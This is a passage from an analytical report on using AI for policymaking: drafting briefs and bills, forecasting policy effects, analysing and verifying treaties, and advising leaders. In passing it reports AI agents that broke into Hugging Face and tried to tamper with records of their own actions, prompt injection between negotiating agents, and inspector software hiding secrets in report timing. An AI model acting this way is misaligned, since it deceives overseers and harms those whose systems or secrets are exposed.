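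General-purpose chatbots had the opposite tendency. Given the same list of items, Gemini 3 Pro scored the Digital Markets Act at 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy. Carvão and colleagues think the chatbots detect only the main theme of a law, but they do not claim their own tool is better. Human experts would need to score the same laws to settle the question.

A more basic limitation is that the tool measures only whether a topic is present, not what the law does about it. A bill that requires companies to report automated research and a bill that exempts them would use many of the same words, so they could get nearly the same score. The scores also leave out whether a law would work, which the interviewed experts said depends heavily on funding and enforcement. For the three drafts, the tool's most useful feature may be that it shows which passages match each item, which the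 team added because policy analysts asked for it. An analyst could use this to quickly find and read the passages on audits in each draft.

### Drafting the text

To draft policy, the system uses the evidence and the chosen option to write a brief, a memo or a bill. Wu and colleagues tested full briefs as well as single sections. The best model, Grok-3-beta, scored 89.6 and GPT-4o scored 68.9, while the two people scored 93.5 and 95.1. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably write better briefs.

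Wu and colleagues also compared particular drafts with the published briefs and found four kinds of failure:

- *Missing substance.* One paper calculated that the most ambitious national plans would remove an extra 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050. GPT-4o left out both numbers and wrote that current plans were insufficient.
- *Invented recommendations.* A paper on who profits from carbon removal discussed the risks of an unregulated market. Qwen3-8B added proposals for public ownership and tax reform that the authors had not made.
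- *Unsuitable language.* DeepSeek-V3 filled a description of research methods with unexplained acronyms and jargon.
- *Vague advice.* For a paper on fossil fuel subsidies, Gemma-3-12B told governments to "build public support", while the researchers' own brief told them to start with the most damaging fuels, especially coal.

Invented recommendations are probably the most dangerous of these in policy work. A reader can recognize vague advice on sight, but has to go back to the source to discover that a sensible proposal has no basis in the research. If an AI-drafted brief on the reporting law recommended a particular threshold, someone would have to check whether any study supported it.

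Measuring the quality of a draft is difficult too, which is why Wu and colleagues used an AI judge. A complete brief scored 0.86 on one standard automatic measure, and still scored 0.83 after they deleted everything except the title. On another measure, a passage scored only 0.41 when they compared it with a paraphrase with the same meaning.

Extra training helped some models. Wu and colleagues extracted 639 examples from 5.6 million policy documents, each showing research turned into policy advice, and had another model rewrite them in the style of a brief. Training on these examples raised Gemma-3-27B's overall score from 71.4 to 73.4, slightly above GPT-4o. The model wrote better full briefs, but its average across the five writing tasks fell from 84.8 to 81.5, mostly because it became much worse at describing a study's methods.

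An error in a bill matters more than one in a brief, because a bill's definitions depend on one another. If the reporting law applies to a "covered developer", changing the definition of that term changes every duty in the bill. Carvão and colleagues describe a project by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University that analyzed 1,804 US bills on AI and automated decisions. The project's software is meant to help people draft and review legislation by tracing how definitions within a bill depend on one another and where a bill has copied language from earlier ones.

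Some governments want AI to do more of the drafting. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write and amend laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. That figure was a forecast for a system the government was still planning, so it is not evidence of how quickly or how well AI can draft laws.

### Reviewing and revising

A reviewing system takes a draft and its sources and returns a list of errors and objections. In two of the Sci2Pol tasks, models had to tell supported claims from unsupported ones, and most scored above 90. But another AI model wrote many of the false claims for the test, which may have made them easy to spot. On claims about health and science from an older dataset, every model scored between 54 and 61, while two people scored 84 and 92. A high score on false claims written for a test is therefore a poor guide to how well a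 model would check a real brief.

Grossmann, a political scientist, writes his own review of an academic paper and then asks three chatbots to review it. He finds their reviews about as good as his and more consistent than the ones journals usually get. He thinks the chatbots may be worse at singling out the most important problem. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits what happened with the voting paper, where the most important problem was a law that neither the instructions nor the original paper had mentioned.

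To find the paper's faults, Straus had to rebuild the dataset, rerun the analysis and compare the code with the text. According to the paper, Claude Code had included only the California counties that eventually adopted the scheme, but the code also included counties that never did. Claude Code had also kept poor records of how it collected its data, which made its decisions harder to trace. People who delegate research to AI can reduce this problem by asking from the start for a log of every source and decision.

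AI's speed is most useful in revision, provided that someone knows what to change. Hall keeps a file of standing instructions for Claude Code and adds a new one whenever he corrects a recurring mistake. The most important instruction is to test every piece of code before reporting that a task is finished, which he says removes almost all the errors that stop a program from running. Such tests would not have caught the outdated definition, because it did not stop the code from running.

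Hall has also built a tool that lets readers change the design choices in his study and see how the results would differ. A similar tool would suit the reporting law, letting legislators change the threshold or the definition of automated research and see at once which companies the law would cover.

### Time saved and quality gained

Hall's test is good evidence that AI can save time on a well-defined update, but we can't calculate the speedup because nobody recorded how many hours Straus took. Hall calls the task close to a best case because it had an existing method to follow and well-organized public data. The hour that Claude Code needed also doesn't include the time spent checking its work. Straus's audit is dated five days after Hall released the paper. If AI-written research becomes common, human review could become the bottleneck.

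Wu and colleagues measured quality but not time. Carvão and colleagues didn't measure how much time their tool saves or whether it leads to better decisions. They cite a study which found that nearly half of the major US federal agencies had experimented with AI by 2020, for purposes that included analyzing regulations. This shows that agencies were interested in AI, but not that they benefited from it.

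Two evaluations that the UK government published in 2025 come closer to measuring the effect on office work. Both concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for writing, summarizing and other office tasks. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial and also observed staff as they did set tasks. Staff with the assistant summarized reports faster and more accurately than staff without it, but analyzed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made its staff more productive.

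Those trials tested the models of late 2024 on routine tasks, so they are a poor guide to what a more capable agent could do for a team writing the reporting law. They do suggest a way to test such an agent, which is to give the same policy question to teams with and without AI, record the hours spent on drafting and checking, and have experts grade the results without knowing which team wrote them. The test would also have to give officials the same models that researchers use, which government procurement rules may not allow.

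## Forecasting what a policy would do

A forecast can be checked against what happens, while experts may disagree about whether a policy brief is good. Carlsmith singled out forecasting as work for AI for this reason, and a good record also gives officials some reason to trust the next forecast. During an intelligence explosion, a government might want to know whether a rival state will sign an agreement or whether a bill will pass in time. It would also want to know what the bill would do, but there is much less evidence of how well AI forecasts the effects of policies.

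### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) gives an example from Nigeria. In October 2025, university lecturers were holding a two-week warning strike, and the question was whether their union would call a new national strike, lasting at least a week, before the end of the year. An AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability at 72%. The union reached a deal with the government instead, so the agent's squared error was $(0.72 - 0)^2 = 0.518$. A stronger AI forecaster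 had put the probability at 30%, for a squared error of 0.09.

One score proves little, since events with a 30% probability do happen three times in ten. Over many questions, though, the Brier score rewards honesty. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term before it is zero only when $p = q$, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

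Researchers also look at two components of the average score. Calibration is whether events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Refinement is how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Someone who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

### How a forecasting agent works

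A forecasting agent is usually a general-purpose language model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and instructions. The agent receives a precise question with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. It searches for relevant pages, reads the promising ones and searches again for whatever is missing. The agents that Liptay and colleagues tested could do this for up to ten rounds. They typically spent five or six minutes on a question and read 5 to 20 pages in full. The average cost per question was between $0.14 and $0.55.

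The agent then reasons about the evidence. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before answering, a bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to each answer. Metaculus also tells the bot that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The bot finishes by stating a probability.

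Most successful systems combine several such forecasts, from repeated runs or from different models, because some of their errors cancel out. Many also adjust the result to correct for past over- or underconfidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that this adjustment improves Brier scores by 0.016 points on yes-or-no questions. It also estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

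### Separating research from judgment

Testing agents on past events is faster than waiting for future ones, but an agent may find the outcome online or have it in its training data. Liptay and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch built Bench to the Future 2 to avoid this problem. It has 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025, almost a quarter of them about regulation and policy. Agents search a frozen collection of 15 million documents instead of the live web, and the main comparisons use only models whose training data ended before October 2025. When the team tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, it seemed to use knowledge of later events.

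To separate research from judgment, the team tested each model in two ways. In one test, the model did its own research. In the other, it received summaries that another system had prepared and couldn't search further, so differences between models came from how they used the same evidence.

| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with the same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
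| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was best only when it did its own research, so its lead came from finding better evidence. Gemini made better use of the summaries, and it reached 0.129 with more detailed instructions. A government could therefore do better by using different models for research and judgment than by using one model for both.

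Liptay and colleagues also built an AI system that they call a state-of-the-art forecaster. Its methods include averaging repeated runs, using forecasts on related questions and correcting for known biases. On a set of 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus and 0.125 for the average of four forecasts, two from Opus and one each from Gemini and GPT-5.4. By the formula above, a forecaster who was always 10 percentage points off would score 0.01 worse than one who always gave the true probability. The result may overstate the new system's accuracy, because the team could have fitted it too closely to these questions. FutureSearch also sells AI forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result.

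Human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found serious errors of reasoning in 24. Opus often misjudged leaders' incentives, or whether they would do what they had announced. In one case it gave a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year, because the house had repeatedly scheduled votes on it but never held them. The house passed it 12 days before Brazil hosted COP30, the UN climate summit, where the government wanted an achievement to present. None of Opus's 17 searches about the bill mentioned the summit. Errors like this matter more in governance work than the average score suggests, because much of politics depends on why someone would want something done at a particular time.

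A frozen collection has a drawback too. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that agents can find only what the test's creators chose to collect. It instead lets agents search an archive and the live web, restricted to material published before the forecast date.

### AI against human forecasters

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. One of the questions was whether any US state or EU country would restrict the development of data centers. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters,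 and its questions cover only about the next four months.

In a stricter test in spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind on Metaculus's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead, so the difference was not statistically significant. A year earlier the bots had trailed by 20 points. But nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

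A third comparison, ForecastBench, is more disputed. It tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the old human baseline as a caveat and planned a new round for fall 2026.

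Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants can see a recent market price for each. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. None, including the superforecasters, did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The institute's simplest models scored 68.1 with the price but only 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Those models couldn't look up news, so a full agent should lose less from not having the price. But a government drafting a confidential proposal has no market price to consult, and these results provide little evidence of how well AI would do there.

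On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems now seem roughly as accurate as strong human forecasters, and they are much cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. An official could afford to ask hundreds of questions before a meeting.

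### Why a conditional forecast is not a policy effect

Officials choosing a policy need to compare what would happen with it and without it. The difference between two conditional forecasts, one that assumes the policy is adopted and one that assumes it isn't, can differ from the policy's actual effect even when both forecasts are perfect.

Suppose a legislature wants to know how the reporting law would affect the risk of a serious AI accident next year. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 200 of them, companies' systems are unusually dangerous and cause a near miss this year. The near miss frightens legislators, who pass the law in 160 of those futures. In the other 800, nothing alarming happens, and legislators pass the law in only 80 of them.

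| | Accidents if the law passes | Accidents if the law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss this year | 64 in 160 futures (40%) | 20 in 40 futures (50%) |
| No near miss | 4 in 80 futures (5%) | 72 in 720 futures (10%) |
| All futures | 68 in 240 futures (28%) | 92 in 760 futures (12%) |

The law reduces the risk in both situations. Yet the correct conditional forecasts are 28% if it passes and 12% if it fails, because the law passes mostly in the futures where AI systems are already dangerous. To find its effect, we have to compare passing it in all 1,000 futures with passing it in none:

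$$\text{with the law: } 0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.12$$

$$\text{without the law: } 0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.18$$

So the law cuts the risk by a third, from 18% to 12%. A forecaster who answered 28% if the law passes and 12% if it doesn't would have the best possible expected Brier score, but a legislator who mistook the difference between those forecasts for the law's effect would think the law raises the risk and vote against it.

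One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with and without a near miss, then combine them as above. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute think this might produce causal forecasts. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The method also depends on including everything that affects both the law's passage and the outcome. If the near miss were a secret known only to legislators, even an agent with perfect judgment would get the law's effect wrong.

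The separate forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. In the table, 160 of the 1,000 futures contain an accident, so a model that gives these conditional probabilities should answer 16% when asked directly for the chance of an accident. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested this kind of consistency in forecasts about stock returns by calculating how much profit a bettor could guarantee from contradictions between a model's probabilities. It found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details could make it about ten times worse. These results are a bad sign for a method that relies on a thousand connected forecasts.

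AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions in general. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the institute found this in tests about a year earlier, and that its researchers still think AI trails the top superforecasters on such questions. Bench to the Future 2 has no conditional questions; Liptay and colleagues leave those to a future version.

Progress in forecasting what a policy would do is hard to measure because we only observe the outcome of the choice that was made. If a law passes, nobody can score the forecast of what would have followed its defeat. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a forecast can influence that choice. If an AI system predicts that a law would cause a disaster, legislators may reject the law, and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The Forecasting Research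 Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the effect directly. Success would show that an AI system can tell causes from correlations in a game, but real legislatures are harder to predict.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that besides a correct estimate of a policy's effect, decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely, what would change that, and how the alternatives compare. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes "scenario planning on tap", which would let people explore the consequences of different choices whenever they like. A reader with experience in scenario planning replied that much of its value comes from getting the relevant people to think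 about the future together. If AI did the thinking, officials might lose the skill and consider only the options it gave them.

### Long horizons and unprecedented events

An AI agent will answer a question about 2040 as readily as one about next month, but its forecast may assume that no intelligence explosion happens. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's agent whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the agent put the chance at 7%. It listed sensible obstacles, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, and called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". An intelligence explosion would be that kind of acceleration, so the estimate would have to be redone in the circumstances this proposal is meant for.

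Nobody can score that forecast for another 14 years, and such slow feedback makes it hard to build or demonstrate skill at these questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate on those. A government can't use that result to decide which group to believe about the longer term.

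Success at short-term forecasting may even teach the wrong habits. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that expecting slow change works well for near-term forecasts but may mislead over longer periods. Metaculus instructs its bots to expect slow change. One of the forecasting errors in Bench to the Future 2 was relying on past frequencies after the process that produced them had been disrupted.

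This would do the most harm in forecasts of AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year. Some of the experts its author consulted see no special problem. Advances in AI are closely related, so the misses may amount to one large error that won't necessarily continue. Others suspect that starting from historical frequencies works badly in this field. The author also asked whether a model could simply assume that AI will advance quickly and forecast from there. The institute's researchers said this fails because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each.

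## Analyzing, negotiating and verifying treaties

A treaty needs the consent of governments that may not trust each other. Suppose two countries that lead in AI want to limit how much computing power companies use for automated AI research. They have to understand each other's drafts, find terms that both prefer to having no treaty, and check that neither is cheating. Researchers have tested AI systems on tasks that resemble drafting and bargaining, but the case for using AI to check compliance still rests on proposals.

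### Comparing texts and finding loopholes

An AI system could compare two drafts clause by clause and list every difference. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments issued separate accounts of an agreement to hold talks on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents" and a next exchange "by November 2026", where the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue", "AI incidents" and "in November 2026".

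"Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers normally use the term for AI that far exceeds human ability. If a treaty left the term undefined, a country that wanted to hide an accident with an ordinary model could argue that the treaty didn't cover it.

Language models can easily spot differences in wording, but finding ways to obey a treaty's terms while defeating its purpose is harder. For example, if a treaty limits computing power per company, a company could split its research between two subsidiaries. If the treaty covers only data centers on a country's own territory, the company could rent some abroad. A government could have one AI system devise such schemes and another check them against the text, and then have its lawyers close the gaps.

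The closest evidence on whether AI can find loopholes in treaties comes from tax law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests language models on checking, completing and inventing strategies for reducing US taxes, and reports that a model found a new one. Tax law is a favorable case because a huge body of rulings shows how the rules apply. Treaties on AI have no such record, and their effect also depends on domestic laws outside the text. Claude Code missed a change in such a law when it updated Hall's study of postal voting. Using AI to find loopholes in treaties is therefore still a proposal. It would also be risky if only one side did it, because that side could sign a text whose gaps it had already found.

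### Searching for terms that both sides prefer

Forethought proposes using AI to explore a large range of possible agreements and examine what different coalitions would think of them. The AI system would need an estimate of how much each party values each term. It could infer this from speeches, votes and past treaties, or governments could provide the information privately. It could then search far more combinations than people can discuss. A treaty with ten open terms and five options for each has $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, possible versions, and 20 countries can form more than a million different coalitions.

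Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. In small groups, they wrote their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted statements the group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose one. The members criticized the chosen draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

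This is good evidence that an AI system can predict what people will endorse and use the predictions to write a compromise, but weaker evidence about treaties, because the participants had no secrets to protect and nothing to lose by agreeing, and nobody had to act on the statement. A government is also harder to model than a person, since its defense and trade ministries may want different things.

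Searching more versions also makes errors in the model of each party more harmful. If the system's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the version that scores highest among ten million will probably be one whose estimate is too high. Negotiators would need to check a short list of quite different versions with their own governments.

### Bargaining between AI agents

Each government could also send an AI agent to bargain for it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes the largest experiment on bargaining between AI agents, a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then bargained with one another in well over 100,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Warm agents reached deals more often, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. These results match earlier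 findings about human negotiators.

Some entrants used tactics that don't work on people, such as prompt injection, which means putting text into the conversation that the other agent mistakes for instructions from its own user. A diplomat may be tricked into revealing something, but the other side can't change their orders just by talking to them. For a treaty, this vulnerability is a more serious problem than mediocre bargaining, because a government whose agent gave away its bottom line might not find out until long after it had signed.

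The competition also gave each agent a clear payoff to pursue. But governments negotiating a treaty often discover what they want as they go, and a legislature may reject the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using agents to explore possible deals than for letting them conclude one.

### Mediating with confidential information

Negotiators hide their limits because revealing them weakens their position, so they sometimes miss good agreements. Forethought suggests that AI tools could process private information without revealing it to anyone. Suppose one country would accept up to 12 inspections a year, while the other needs at least 8. Each tells a mediating system its limit. The system reports that a deal is possible, proposes the midpoint of 10, and then deletes both limits.

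Confidentiality doesn't make the parties honest. The second country would do better by claiming to need 11 inspections, since the midpoint would rise to 11.5. If the first country also exaggerated and claimed it could accept only 9, the system would find no overlap and the talks would fail, even though a deal was available. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. When a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A more intelligent mediator can't escape this result through better mediation, but it could if it had an independent way to learn the truth.

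The mediator's answers also leak information. A country could enter false demands for 16 inspections, then 14, then 12, and the first "yes" would reveal its rival's limit. The parties would have to restrict how often each could query the mediator, and they would need to trust both the software and the machine it runs on. Mediation between states with secret information is so far only a proposal.

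### Designing the monitoring and inspecting sites

A limit on computing power does little if nobody can check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check, including security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programs that protect whistleblowers. These approaches are largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat several of them. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. AI labor could help by designing devices and then searching for ways to fool them, though the paper gives no evidence that this would succeed.

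AI could also carry out inspections. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but this may also let an inspector from a rival country learn military or commercial secrets. Forethought proposes using AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak these secrets. For example, both countries could examine the software before installing it on sealed hardware in the data center being inspected. The AI inspector would read the center's records, report only whether the center had complied, and delete everything else.

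This arrangement could fail if the host feeds the inspector false records. That is a realistic worry because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Independent measurements of a data center's electricity use could expose some false records. The arrangement could also fail if the other country hides code in the inspector that encodes secrets in its reports, for example in their exact timing. Limiting each report to a single word at a fixed hour would leave little room for a hidden message.

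False alarms are harder to deal with. Suppose an AI inspector detects 95% of violations and wrongly accuses 5% of the sites that comply. If 2 out of 200 data centers violate the treaty, it will accuse about 2 correctly and about 10 wrongly. An accused country will demand the evidence, but the inspector has deleted it. The secrecy that persuades governments to admit the inspector therefore makes its accusations difficult to act on. The treaty could let human inspectors follow up each accusation, but they would then see some of the secrets the AI inspector was supposed to protect.

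Nobody has shown that an AI inspector can meet these demands in a real arms-control setting, so the whole idea rests on proposal alone.

### A deal to share power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) describes a deal that rivals could make only before they know who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose the winner would control all future resources, and one country has a 20% chance of winning. It can keep that chance or accept a guaranteed 20% of the resources.

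A country that values resources in direct proportion to their amount would be indifferent. But extra resources usually matter less to someone who already has a lot. A simple way to represent this is to let the value of a share $s$ be its square root:

$$\text{value of the deal} = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$$

$$\text{value of the race} = 0.2 \times \sqrt{1} + 0.8 \times \sqrt{0} = 0.20$$

The certain share is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. Its rival, which has the other 80% chance, gains as well:

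| | Country with a 20% chance | Country with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Value of a certain share equal to its chance | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Smallest share worth accepting | 4% | 64% |

The last row follows from setting $\sqrt{s}$ equal to the chance of winning, $p$, which gives $s = p^2$. Any deal that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36% is therefore better for both than racing. An AI system could calculate this range, but the two countries would still have to bargain over where to settle within it.

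The two countries may also disagree about the odds. A deal is possible only if the squares of each country's estimate of its own chance of winning sum to at most 1. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, the sum is 0.98 and a deal is just possible, but at 75% the sum is 1.13 and they will race. Forethought suggests that forecasting systems with strong track records could bring the countries' expectations closer together, and in the second case even a small correction could make a deal possible.

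The calculation assumes that leaders value additional resources less the more they already have. A leader who wants above all to dominate a rival might prefer the gamble. The calculation also leaves out the damage the race itself could do, which would make a deal more attractive.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

Once the stronger country has won, keeping its promise lowers the value of its position from 1 to 0.89 and brings it nothing in return. Countries often keep ordinary treaties because they expect to deal with each other again and can retaliate against a country that cheats. Here, the loser may have no way to retaliate.

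Each country can prefer the deal to racing even if it has some doubt that the other would keep its promise. Let $h$ be the probability that the stronger country would keep its promise after winning, and assume that the weaker country would keep its own. The deal is then worth $0.45 \times (0.2 + 0.8h)$ to the weaker country, which is more than the 0.20 from racing if $h$ is above about 31%. By the same reasoning, the stronger country needs to believe there is at least a 47% chance that the weaker one would keep its promise.

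Signing the deal does little to create this confidence, because a country that intends to cheat would sign too. It would still take everything if it won, and it might receive a share if it lost.

A more promising approach is to ensure the loser keeps some leverage. To prevent extreme concentrations of power, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. A country that made an essential component could stop supplying a winner that broke its promise, at least until the winner learned to make the component itself. This would not reassure a rival outside the group of democracies.

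Forethought also raises the possibility of letting sufficiently robust AI systems enforce parts of a treaty. To enforce a power-sharing deal, such a system would have to resist the winner of the race, which by then would control the most capable AI in the world. Both countries would also have to be confident, before the race ended, that the system didn't secretly favor one of them. Establishing that would require solving much of the alignment problem, so the deal might not be possible until the technology that would decide the race existed.

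### Promises that bind too well

Technology that made promises credible would also make threats credible. Suppose a state threatens a cyberattack unless its neighbor pays 20 units of money. The attack would cost the neighbor 50 and the attacker 5. Without a binding commitment, the neighbor can refuse, since the attacker would gain nothing by spending 5 after the refusal. But if the attacker has set up an AI system that will attack after a refusal and can't be recalled, the neighbor does better to pay 20 than to lose 50.

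The neighbor could protect itself by first installing a system that always refuses such demands. Each side would then have a reason to commit before the other, and if both did so at about the same time, the attack would go ahead and both would lose. Forethought warns of this kind of race. A treaty could ban irrevocable threats, but inspectors would have to distinguish them from ordinary automated defenses.

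Treaties risk premature lock-in even when everyone signs freely. Two governments might permanently divide the resources of space between their citizens, and later conclude that some AI systems deserve moral consideration and a share of their own. A perfectly enforced treaty would prevent them from correcting the mistake. They could include an expiry date or a procedure for amendments, but either would make the original promise less credible. In the power-sharing deal, the winner could wait for the expiry date. A reasonable compromise would be to make only a few protections permanent, such as a minimum share for each party, and leave the rest open to revision.

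### The US-China dialogue since September 2026

Real talks between the two leading AI powers are at a much earlier stage. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange and to set up the channel for reporting AI incidents.

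On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

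This is the most substantial result so far, but it rests on Bessent's word. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. China's foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that neither side has published rules or a way to check them. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends an older one to more kinds of military action.

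The next round of the dialogue, for which UDN gave a date of November 27, may not have happened. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying a South China Morning Post report, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

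The incident channel needs considerable preparation before it can work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and they will probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also wants the two sides to align their definitions of AI accidents, according to Free Press Journal.

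None of these accounts mentions AI tools being used in the talks, whether to prepare positions, compare texts or check compliance, though officials may have used them privately. The incident channel would be a sensible place to try them openly, because the tasks are small and people could check the results. An AI system could compare the two countries' definitions of an accident and list cases that only one of them covers. It could also help remove secrets from incident reports, which matters because Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

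## Advising leaders in a crisis

An incident channel would let two governments talk during an emergency, but each leader would still have to decide what to do. Suppose AI agents run by a company in one country break into the computers that control another country's power grid. The attacked country's leader doesn't know whether the rival government ordered the attack, and may have only hours to decide whether to retaliate. Before anyone knows what went wrong, the company's chief executive has to decide whether to shut down all of its agents. Both could ask an AI system for advice, but researchers have more often tested how AI models behave when they play the leader than when they advise one.

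### What the adviser would do

The adviser would start by collecting reports from grid engineers, intelligence agencies and the press, marking which claims have independent confirmation, and pointing out what nobody has checked. Forethought has sketched a tool for part of this job, called "automated OSINT" (open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information). Much of what a head of government needs to know is secret, so the adviser would also need access to classified networks.

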